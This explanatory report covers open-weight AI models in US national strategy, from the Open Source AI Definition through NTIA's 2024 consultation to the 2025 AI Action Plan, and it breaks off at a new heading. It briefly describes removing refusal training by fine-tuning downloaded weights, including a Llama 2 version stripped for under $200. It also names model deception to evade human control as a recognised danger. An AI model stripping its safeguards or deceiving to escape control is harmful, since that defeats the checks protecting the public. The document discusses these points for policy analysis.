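# Open-source AI in US national strategy and the debate over requiring frontier models to be open

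## What open models are and what a requirement to release them would mean

In politics and the press, "open-source AI" loosely means AI models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish models for anyone to copy. The difference has become a matter of US national strategy because officials have treated downloadable models both as a way to compete with China and as a possible danger. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages companies to publish their models. Some researchers and think tanks want to go further and require developers to release frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

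An AI model has several parts, and companies publish them in different combinations. The effect of a release requirement would depend on which parts it covered.

### What a developer can publish

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a user's text to predict what text comes next. In training, a computer runs trillions of words through the program and keeps adjusting the weights so that the predictions improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights and the program can run the finished model without paying for the training again.

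An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest, with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot first offered it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online eleven days later. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Graham and Xu, 2026) reports the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is a family of much smaller models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 published it with the data, code and records of its training.

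| Part | What a user can do with it | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, keep it, alter it by further training | Yes | Yes, with versions saved at intermediate points |
| Code for running the model | Load the weights and get answers | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Repeat the training or change the method | Not in full | Yes |
| Training data | See what the model learned from, rebuild it | Not in full | Yes |
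| Documentation | Understand the design and its tested limits | 47-page technical report | Technical report and training logs |
| Licence | Know which uses are lawful | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large firms | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |

A company that downloads K3 can keep its own documents in-house, adapt the model to them and go on using it after Moonshot has moved on to other work, but it cannot find out what data K3 was trained on. For the model described in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text for the main stage of training, along with the mixture they actually used. Researchers can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the training text, or check whether test questions leaked into the data and inflated the score. Ai2 lists outside studies that used its releases to find unintended behaviour,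 gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 chose the studies itself, but tracing reused text, at least, is hardly possible without the training data.

Closed models also differ in how much access they allow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, four of them closed. At the lowest, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the second, people can use it through an app. At the third, a programming interface lets them build it into other software, and at the fourth, they can also train it further on the developer's machines. At all four levels the developer can see requests, refuse them, change the model or withdraw it. Publishing the weights ends that control, which is why most of the policy argument is about the weights.

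Hardware limits how many people can run a published model themselves. K3 activates 104 billion of its weights at a time, and according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, running it takes a powerful server with several specialised processors. Most people who want K3 will therefore rent it from a company that hosts it, and the licence restricts the larger hosts. Moonshot AI's terms require a business that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Graham and Xu point out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

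### The Open Source AI Definition

Whether K3 counts as "open source" has a fairly definite answer. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves licences for open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. An open-source AI system, under this definition, is one that people are free to use for any purpose without asking permission, to study, to modify, and to share with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little if the necessary parts are missing, so the developer must also supply whatever a person would need to modify the system properly:

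- the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The last item is the contested one. A developer must list all training data that is publicly available or for sale and say where to get it, but may describe data it cannot lawfully share instead of publishing it. The main example in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is medicine, where privacy law protects patients' records. A hospital could use the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Copyright causes a similar problem, because a law that lets a company train on a text often forbids the company to redistribute it. Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model without all of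 its data. The initiative answers that requiring all the data to be published would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released six models, the largest with 375 billion weights, roughly a seventh of K3's size. The accompanying paper, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 21.6 terabytes of published training data and 380 intermediate checkpoints, but users must use the published code to regenerate the data for the later stages of training. In the team's own tests against four open-weight models of about the same date, the largest model came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks and did worse on expert-level science questions.

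Most models that their makers or the press call "open" fall short of the definition, usually because the data and training code are missing. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) tabulates what the leading developers publish. Of the six models it covers with public weights, five came with neither training data nor training code: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 1. Google and Meta also restrict what users may do with the weights. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, an earlier OLMo, Google's T5 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The initiative does not certify individual models, so it has not ruled on K3, but K3 falls short because its training data is neither published nor fully described and because large hosting firms need Moonshot's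 permission to use it.

Some people think the emphasis on weights is a mistake. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that downloadable weights let people run a model but not learn why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model. That's open distribution," he said. Government documents often ignore the distinction. Nobel and colleagues found that the 2025 Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. This does little harm in a statement of encouragement, but in a statute it would leave a company unsure whether it had to publish only the weights or its entire development process.

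### Changing a model, and why release is permanent

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. It costs far less than training from scratch and is the main reason people want weights. Firms and researchers use it to teach models skills such as a minority language or the conventions of legal drafting. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more training of this kind and the same number of weights, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on Japanese financial certification exams.

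The same technique removes safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that run closed models also filter what goes in and comes out. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters off and train the refusals away with a set of harmful examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often failed to catch the damage. Licence terms offer little protection, and Meta's models allegedly turned up in Chinese military work that its licence forbade. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful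 ability. Nobody yet knows how well such measures hold up against determined attackers.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to weights, so a rival can distil a closed model by asking it many questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot had not publicly responded at the time of the release. If the accusation is right, keeping a model closed slows the spread of its abilities but does not stop it.

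Publishing a model's weights, however, cannot be undone. A website such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a model, which will deter casual users but won't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can't fix those copies either. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the company fixes it once for every user, but people running a downloaded model may never install the corrected version. Congress could therefore repeal a release mandate, but it could not take back any model published while the law was in force. A company that wrongly withheld a model could still release it a year later, though users would have lost a year's use of it.

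### Marginal risk

A model could help someone do harm without its publication making the world more dangerous, because the same help may be available elsewhere. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it does not. The expected harm without publication is the baseline, and it includes the harm that closed models, existing open models and other tools such as search engines already make possible.

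Either quantity is hard to estimate, and Bengio and colleagues add that small increments accumulate. If each of twelve successive releases raised expected harm by 2 per cent over the level after the previous release, expected harm would end up about 27 per cent higher than at the start, even though no single release looked alarming.

The baseline also depends on who is deciding. A single company can argue that a competitor will publish an equivalent model next month, so its own release brings the harm forward by a few weeks at most. A legislature considering a mandate for every frontier developer cannot make that argument, because its law would cause all of those releases. It has to compare a world with the rule to a world without it. The same comparison applies to the benefits, so a mandate should be credited only with the competition it adds beyond what K3 and other voluntary releases already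 provide.

### From restriction to requirement

Governments can take six positions on publication, and people often confuse neighbouring ones. At one end, a government restricts publication. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its safety duties would have continued after release, and a developer that has given away its weights cannot carry them out. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on AI imports from China, and in the summer of 2026 officials were discussing ways to block or discourage American use of Chinese open-weight models. Such measures are hard to enforce against copies on private machines but can be applied to cloud companies. K3's licence pushes those companies into contracts with Moonshot, which are an obvious target for regulators.

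A government may also simply permit publication, or go further and encourage openness by praising it and removing obstacles. The 2025 AI Action Plan takes the second approach. It favours open models but leaves each developer to decide whether to release one.

A government can back its preference for open models with subsidies. The National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science, as Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes. Such funding mostly helps organisations that already wanted to publish. To influence the others, a government can require developers to publish in return for grants, public contracts or protection from lawsuits. The conditions can be narrow. Nobel and colleagues suggest that agencies could demand open documentation and compatible interfaces from a supplier whose model stays proprietary. A company may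 decline, though this is less of a real choice when the benefit is hard to do without.

Only the last position, a requirement, takes the decision away from the developer. US national strategies have not adopted it, and the proposals for an openness mandate come from outside government. Anyone drafting one would have to say which developers it covers, which parts of the model they must publish, how soon after launch, under what licence, and whether a model that fails safety tests is exempt. The effect would depend heavily on these details. If the mandate required companies to publish weights but didn't address licensing, any company could copy Moonshot's terms and charge the firms that host its model. A mandate modelled on the Open Source AI Definition would rule out those terms and expose training methods that companies regard as their main commercial secret.

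The case for moving towards or away from a requirement depends on two factual questions. The first is how openness affects competition and resilience: whether downloadable models let more firms build and sell AI, help American technology keep its position abroad against Chinese models, and let users keep working when a provider fails or a government orders a model offline, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026. The second is how much openness adds to misuse, especially in cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons, beyond what attackers can already do with existing open models and other tools.

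## What federal documents said about open models from 2016 to 2024

The US government favoured openness in AI for years before downloadable models became a policy question. For officials in 2016, openness meant public datasets for training AI and free software for building it. Model weights became a separate subject in October 2023, when President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of publishing them. The study appeared in July 2024, and its main recommendation was to let publication continue and watch for signs of danger.

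### Open data and free software

The first National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, from 2016, set priorities for public research money. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government-funded computing research. One of its strategies dealt with shared resources, on the argument that progress would suffer if only a few organisations held the data needed to train and test AI. The remedy was more public datasets, from government and where possible from industry, and more open-source software libraries. The examples were Weka, MALLET and OpenNLP, free toolkits with which a developer could build small systems for jobs such as sorting documents. The plan also encouraged agencies to use open AI tools themselves and to contribute algorithms and software to open-source projects. (A separate White House policy of the same year made agencies share some of their own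 code.)

In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI, which directed every agency to review its own data and models and look for ways to open them to outside researchers without compromising safety, security, privacy or confidentiality. The call for openness now covered models as well as data, but only the government's own models. An update of the strategic plan later that year repeated the 2016 passage on open-source software almost word for word. Most of the new material in that part of the plan was about the need to pay for labelling and documenting federal datasets, check that the data agencies shared was fit for use, and give researchers enough computing power to work with it.

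The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the White House coordinates research across agencies, published the next revision, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, in May 2023. Like its predecessors, it guided federal research, so it could not stop a company from publishing a model or keeping one closed.

Companies had meanwhile begun to train large language models that other people could copy and adapt. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and that summer Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Developers could now get a capable model by downloading its weights instead of training one with a dataset and a toolkit.

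### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It was a long order that ranged from visas to veterans' healthcare. Its provisions on powerful models relied on a new category, the dual-use foundation model. "Dual-use" is a term from export control for things with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other people build products. To fall into the category, a model had to:

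- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels);
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which is another word for weights;
- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it did.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities was still in the category even if its safeguards made it refuse harmful requests. This matters most for open models, because users can train the refusals away.

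Companies developing such models had to report to the federal government under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

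The threshold measured the scale of training, while the definition concerned danger, so a model could meet one without meeting the other. In either case, this part of the order required only disclosure. It did not stop a company that had reported its test results and where it kept its weights from posting those weights online.

Biden addressed the publication of model weights separately, in section 4.6 of his 2023 executive order on AI. He acknowledged that making weights widely available could bring substantial benefits to innovation and also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back with policy recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning, the benefits to research (including safety research), and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing those risks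 and benefits.

### The consultation

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises presidents on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA requested public comment on 26 February (NTIA, 2024), received 332 replies and held two public events. Its 30 July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), drew largely on this feedback, and also on published research.

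Many of the commenters had a stake in the answer. Meta, Stability AI and Databricks published open models, Hugging Face hosted them, and OpenAI sold access to closed ones. Trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce and research institutes such as RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also commented. Some of the commenters' views appear in the notes to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the web version of the report's policy chapter. Databricks thought the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights. Google called the benefits of open models profound but warned that their use could accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, wanted developers to offer a model through a controlled service first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged after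 a sufficient time.

Comments like these are good evidence of what people want but weaker evidence about quantities. Commenters gave different estimates of how long open models took to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI described a gap that had shrunk from about 28 months to about eight. Meta and the non-profit developer EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure. NTIA wrote only that similar abilities would probably reach open models "within months or years".

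### The risks and benefits NTIA weighed

The agency judged the evidence by marginal risk, and commenters generally supported this, from Meta and Microsoft to Mozilla and a group of academics. Its version of the test was demanding. A risk or benefit counted only if it met three conditions:

- it differed in size between open and closed versions of these powerful models;
- it was greater than for other technology, such as search engines, and for smaller AI models;
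- it came from future releases, over and above the models already published.

The last condition mattered mainly for proposals to restrict weights.

NTIA concluded that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. Making a pathogen or toxin also takes equipment, materials and skill that text does not supply. The agency had few studies to go on, and it expected that later models might differ, especially those trained on specialised data. The Johns Hopkins centre pointed out that none of the small studies so far had evaluated a general model deliberately trained on material such as virology literature. It also reported that, less than a month after the release of Evo, a DNA model, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

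The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. The security firm CrowdStrike had reported that criminals used Llama 2 to help write a tool for stealing employees' login details, and researchers had stripped the safety training from a version of the same model for less than $200. But attackers could already download hacking tools for free, and many had little reason to abandon methods that worked. Open models also help defenders, who can run them on sensitive data without sending it to another company. The agency called the marginal risk unclear and thought attackers might gain most in the near term in phishing and other forms of deception.

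The foreign-policy arguments also conflicted. Countries such as China could build on American open models instead of paying to train their own, which would undercut the export controls on advanced chips. They could also adapt the models for military use without the developer knowing. But if American open models were good and free, other countries might adopt them instead of Chinese ones, which would give the United States more say over technical standards. OpenAI reported that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, and cited this as an advantage of keeping a model closed, because it could see what they were doing. NTIA also noted that the hackers had used a closed model although open ones were available.

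The evidence of harm was strong only for sexual imagery. The agency found that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people, compared with both closed models and older tools. A person needs only a set of pictures to fine-tune an open image model, and no company can refuse the request. However, the models responsible were too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so a rule based on that definition would not have covered them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main example, has 860 million parameters, while the report covered models with at least 10 billion.

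Size was also a poor guide to ability. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, but only the Llama 2 model met the definition.

NTIA was cautious about the effect of open weights on competition. Open weights lower the cost of starting a business that uses AI, and they protect a start-up from a supplier that might cut off its access. They are much less help to anyone who wants to train a leading model. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed national computing resource for academic researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA warned that a wide choice of downloadable models could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled the computing power and the skilled staff. That caution applies equally to an openness mandate, which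 would increase the number of published models without giving anyone else the computing power or staff to train new ones.

### Why the agency chose monitoring

NTIA compared three approaches. The government could restrict the publication of weights, for example through a ban, export controls or a compulsory staged release. It could monitor the field and prepare to respond. Or it could accept openness, perhaps promoting it with subsidies, procurement rules or regulatory support. None of these would have required developers to publish weights. NTIA did recommend testing and disclosure through audits of certain closed models, compulsory where the government had the authority, because the abilities of closed models indicate what open models will be able to do later.

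The case for restriction was that it would keep dangerous abilities from people who could not develop them themselves. The agency countered that restrictions would slow research (including safety research), drive talent and investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The last argument has grown stronger since 2024, because a ban on American developers would not apply to a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. Several commenters, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had written that year that no such general right exists.

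A hands-off policy would have left the government less able to understand the risks as they developed, and subsidies might have made those risks worse.

NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It added that prohibiting publication would cut off research that could produce better evidence. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but waiting is also risky because publication is permanent. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk might arrive only after models with the dangerous ability had been released. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its recommendation depended on building that capacity first.

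### Collect, evaluate, act

The government would run the monitoring as a cycle. To collect evidence, it would standardise tests and audits, do its own research and pay for outside research. It would keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones, and for each it would choose indicators to watch, set thresholds and plan responses.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A long runway lets officials see a danger in a closed model and decide what to do before anyone can download an equivalent. If it shrinks to a few months, the government has only that long to decide. NTIA also wanted better ways to identify which models to examine, based on training data, tested abilities and number of users as well as size. It wanted more staff who could judge those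 models, including lawyers and social scientists.

Action would follow if a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. That could mean stopping publication, but stricter controls on laboratory materials, better filters for phishing emails or support for victims might do more good than restricting a model.

NTIA attached an example, for illustration only, of how to assess the risk that a model lets more people build a weapon. Evaluators ask how much training a person would need to build it with the model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. They use the two answers to identify possible responses. In the grid below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of particular kinds, "materials" means restricting materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models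 with, for example, biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
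| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells freely, the government would consider restricting either the model or the materials. If building it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would take no action. If an amateur could build it even though the materials are already tightly regulated, the only response in the grid is to restrict models.

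### The trouble with the baseline

The main objection to a marginal-risk test is that small increases in risk accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned. If officials compare each new model only with those already published, the baseline level of risk rises with every release.

NTIA had partly anticipated this problem with the marginal-risk test. The agency wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. It intended the test to prevent stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. But it did not explain how to add up incremental risks.

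The worked example comes closer to solving the problem because its thresholds are absolute. The test is whether a hobbyist could now build the weapon, whatever the previous model allowed, so it would eventually detect help that accumulated slowly. But the agency also required the marginal risks to outweigh the marginal benefits before the government acted, which reintroduces the moving baseline. A government that used the scheme would have to decide which comparison prevailed.

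### What became of the recommendations

New America's Open Technology Institute, which supports open models, welcomed the report's broad approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). The institute had urged the agency to focus on marginal risk. In a fact sheet issued the same day as the report, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting wide availability, although the report had found that nobody could yet say whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

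The recommendations were non-binding advice to the president. Less than six months later, on 20 January 2025, Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the basis for the order's reporting duty and the policy that the monitoring plan was meant to serve.

Some later measures nevertheless resemble what NTIA had proposed. The federal government still did not restrict the publication of model weights, and even the export rule issued in the Biden administration's last days, in January 2025, exempted published weights. NTIA had suggested subsidies for open models, and the National Science Foundation's joint award with Nvidia to Ai2 is one. NTIA had also wanted the government to examine leading closed models as an early warning. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026,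 gives officials early access to the most advanced models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks are similar to those in Order 14110. The Trump administration made these later choices for its own reasons, and they do not form a standing cycle of indicators, thresholds and planned responses. The 2026 order also relies on companies to volunteer, whereas NTIA had been prepared to compel some audits.

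## The 2025 AI Action Plan and what followed from it

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a new policy. Three of them published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, notes that the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments. The plan does not bind companies, and CSET notes that its main items are proposals limited to the tools federal agencies already have.

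Open models take up one short section of the plan's 23 pages. A year earlier NTIA had considered promoting them but recommended monitoring instead. The White House now chose promotion. The section doesn't mention misuse, whereas Biden had asked about benefits and risks together. Officials addressed dangerous abilities elsewhere in the plan. They wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test American frontier models for national security risks, arguing that these models show what adversaries will have later. They also wanted every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from firms that screen their orders. That measure resembles the "materials" option in NTIA's grid, because it targets what a weapon-maker has to buy, whichever model gave the advice.

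### The reasons for wanting open models

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full the plan's section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The section opens with four reasons why open models are valuable: they help start-ups, firms with sensitive data and academic researchers, and they support American influence abroad.

Officials wrote that start-ups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Nathan Lambert, who had helped write Ai2's comments to the White House, broadly agreed in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary published on Interconnects the day the plan was released. He wrote that start-ups use open models a great deal because training a model from scratch is expensive, but that most of them were using Alibaba's Qwen. The officials' argument therefore supports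 open models from any country, since an American start-up gets the same independence from a Chinese model as from an American one, unless the government later restricts the Chinese one.

The second group is businesses and governments with data that they can't send to a closed provider. Lambert saw such uses slowly growing in fields such as health care. A hospital keeps its records in-house if it runs a small model on its own server, but not if it rents a model the size of Kimi K3 from a hosting company. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that none of the recommended actions encourages federal agencies to use open models, which makes the mention of governments odd. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, had suggested in 2023 that federal purchasing rules should favour open source. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global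 Strategies told FedScoop that proprietary software was often the right choice, and that the plan was the wrong place to be too prescriptive.

Officials called open models essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often need a model's "weights and training data". Olmo 3 would meet both needs, while Kimi K3, without its training data, would meet only the first, although the title of the plan's section covers both models. Lambert cared most about this point. He feared that without better fully open models, academics would have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study. He gave himself about 18 months to close that gap through an effort he called the American DeepSeek Project.

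The last reason concerns America's position abroad. Officials wrote that open models might become global standards in parts of business and in academic research, and so have "geostrategic value". Such standards spread as engineers learn one family of models, write tools for it and publish research that uses it, and newcomers then choose the same family because the tools exist. Lambert thought Chinese companies were already working to win over Western developers in this way. The geostrategic reason is the only one of the four that requires the models to be American. It is also the least certain, since the drafters wrote only that open models "could" become standards.

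The AI Action Plan called for open models "founded on American values". It also asked CAISI to check Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Lambert agreed that Chinese open models often repeat simple political messages, but he called the comparison of values a slippery slope. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to give different political answers, so neither American nor Chinese developers can guarantee its values after releasing the weights.

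### Who decides on release

In the sentence most important to the debate over a mandate, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government's part is to create a supportive environment. This rejects a requirement to publish. It also rejects a ban on publishing, which was the question under debate during the Biden administration. Lambert concluded that the administration was unlikely to ban Qwen or DeepSeek for the time being, and he was right for about a year. By the summer of 2026, officials were discussing ways to block Chinese models.

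He also thought the sentence explained why leading Western companies published so few models. They were free to do so but would make little money from it. If the government expected open models to come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, it could do little except avoid getting in their way. Otherwise it would have to fund organisations with no closed product to protect.

Elsewhere, the plan proposes attaching openness conditions to public benefits. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the datasets their AI models use, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. Reviewers of new grant proposals would consider the datasets that applicants had already released. Companies testing products in "regulatory sandboxes", where agencies let them try AI tools quickly, would commit to sharing data and results. These conditions cover data and findings but not model weights. The White House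 could have written a similar condition for models trained partly with federal money and still left the decision to developers, who could refuse the money.

### The five actions

The section ends with five recommended actions, none of which has a sum of money or a deadline attached.

The most original proposal is a financial market for computing power. A start-up that wants a thousand AI processors must often commit to renting them for two or three years to get a low price. Suppose a three-year contract costs $2 per processor per hour, while short-term rental costs $3. Three months of training would cost about $6.5 million at the short-term price, while the three-year contract would cost about $53 million. Many start-ups would pay the higher hourly rate if they could find a thousand processors available at the same time. Officials wanted computing power to trade like oil and other commodities,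 with a spot market, where buyers pay today's price for immediate delivery, and a forward market, where the two sides agree a price now for later delivery. A company with a long contract could then sell the months it did not need, and a laboratory could fix its computing costs before it hired anyone.

Such a market would reduce the commitment that is the obstacle for an investor-backed start-up. A university department that cannot raise $6.5 million would gain much less.

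Two of the actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives academics computing time, data and access to models. The White House wanted more contributions from technology companies and a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR. Lambert supported this but doubted that it would produce good open models, because NAIRR gives small amounts of computing to many people. If 500 universities shared 10,000 processors equally, each would have 20, too few to train a leading model.

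Congress would have to act to make NAIRR permanent. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, was among the bills announced in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The bills cleared the committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Jay Obernolte, who led work on the package, hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote in December.

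The White House also promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan to succeed those of 2016, 2019 and 2023. The Action Plan refers to it in its parts on open models, new approaches to AI, and research on understanding and controlling models, so much of the detail depends on it. More than a year later, on 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* that OSTP still owed an AI plan.

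The remaining action directed NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed out that the same agency had run the consultation on open weights under Biden. Lambert had not expected this item and thought it would be hard to carry out, but he saw the point of it, since more customers would give American companies a reason to release open models. The wording doesn't specify American models, however, so a small firm that took the advice in 2025 might well have chosen Qwen, which is Chinese.

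| Action | Responsible | Dated steps to December 2026 (not exhaustive) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial market for computing power | Commerce's standards institute (NIST), OSTP and the NAIRR pilot, with industry | July 2026: budget guidance tells agencies to seek partnerships or buy commercial computing where cost-effective; no sum given |
| More private computing, models and data for researchers | NAIRR pilot at NSF, with technology companies | August 2025: NSF and Nvidia commit $152 million to Ai2, in an award separate from the pilot |
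| Lasting organisation to run NAIRR | NAIRR pilot at NSF | Summer 2026: CREATE AI Act clears House Science Committee; not on the House floor by 17 September |
| New National AI R&D Strategic Plan | OSTP | August 2026: OSTP still owes an AI plan, according to Stan |
| Meetings to spread open models among smaller firms | NTIA | September 2026: a bill giving the Commerce Department a wider duty of this kind passes a House subcommittee |

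The Ai2 award is the clearest example of public funding for open models. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The announcement came three weeks after the Action Plan, so NSF and Nvidia must have negotiated most of the award beforehand. The award therefore suggests that the plan endorsed an existing policy rather than creating a new one.

Other parts of the plan moved faster. On the day of publication, Trump signed three executive orders, on permits for data centres, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. None of them carried out the five actions on open models, but the export order led to a rule that affects open models. The Commerce Department invited companies to propose packages of American AI for sale abroad, and took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Normally, whoever owns the model in a package must be at least 51 per cent American-owned. For an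 open-weight model, a qualifying American firm can meet the test by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting the model instead of owning it. This exception makes sense because anyone can build a service on downloadable weights, so the American contribution may be the service.

### The argument about money

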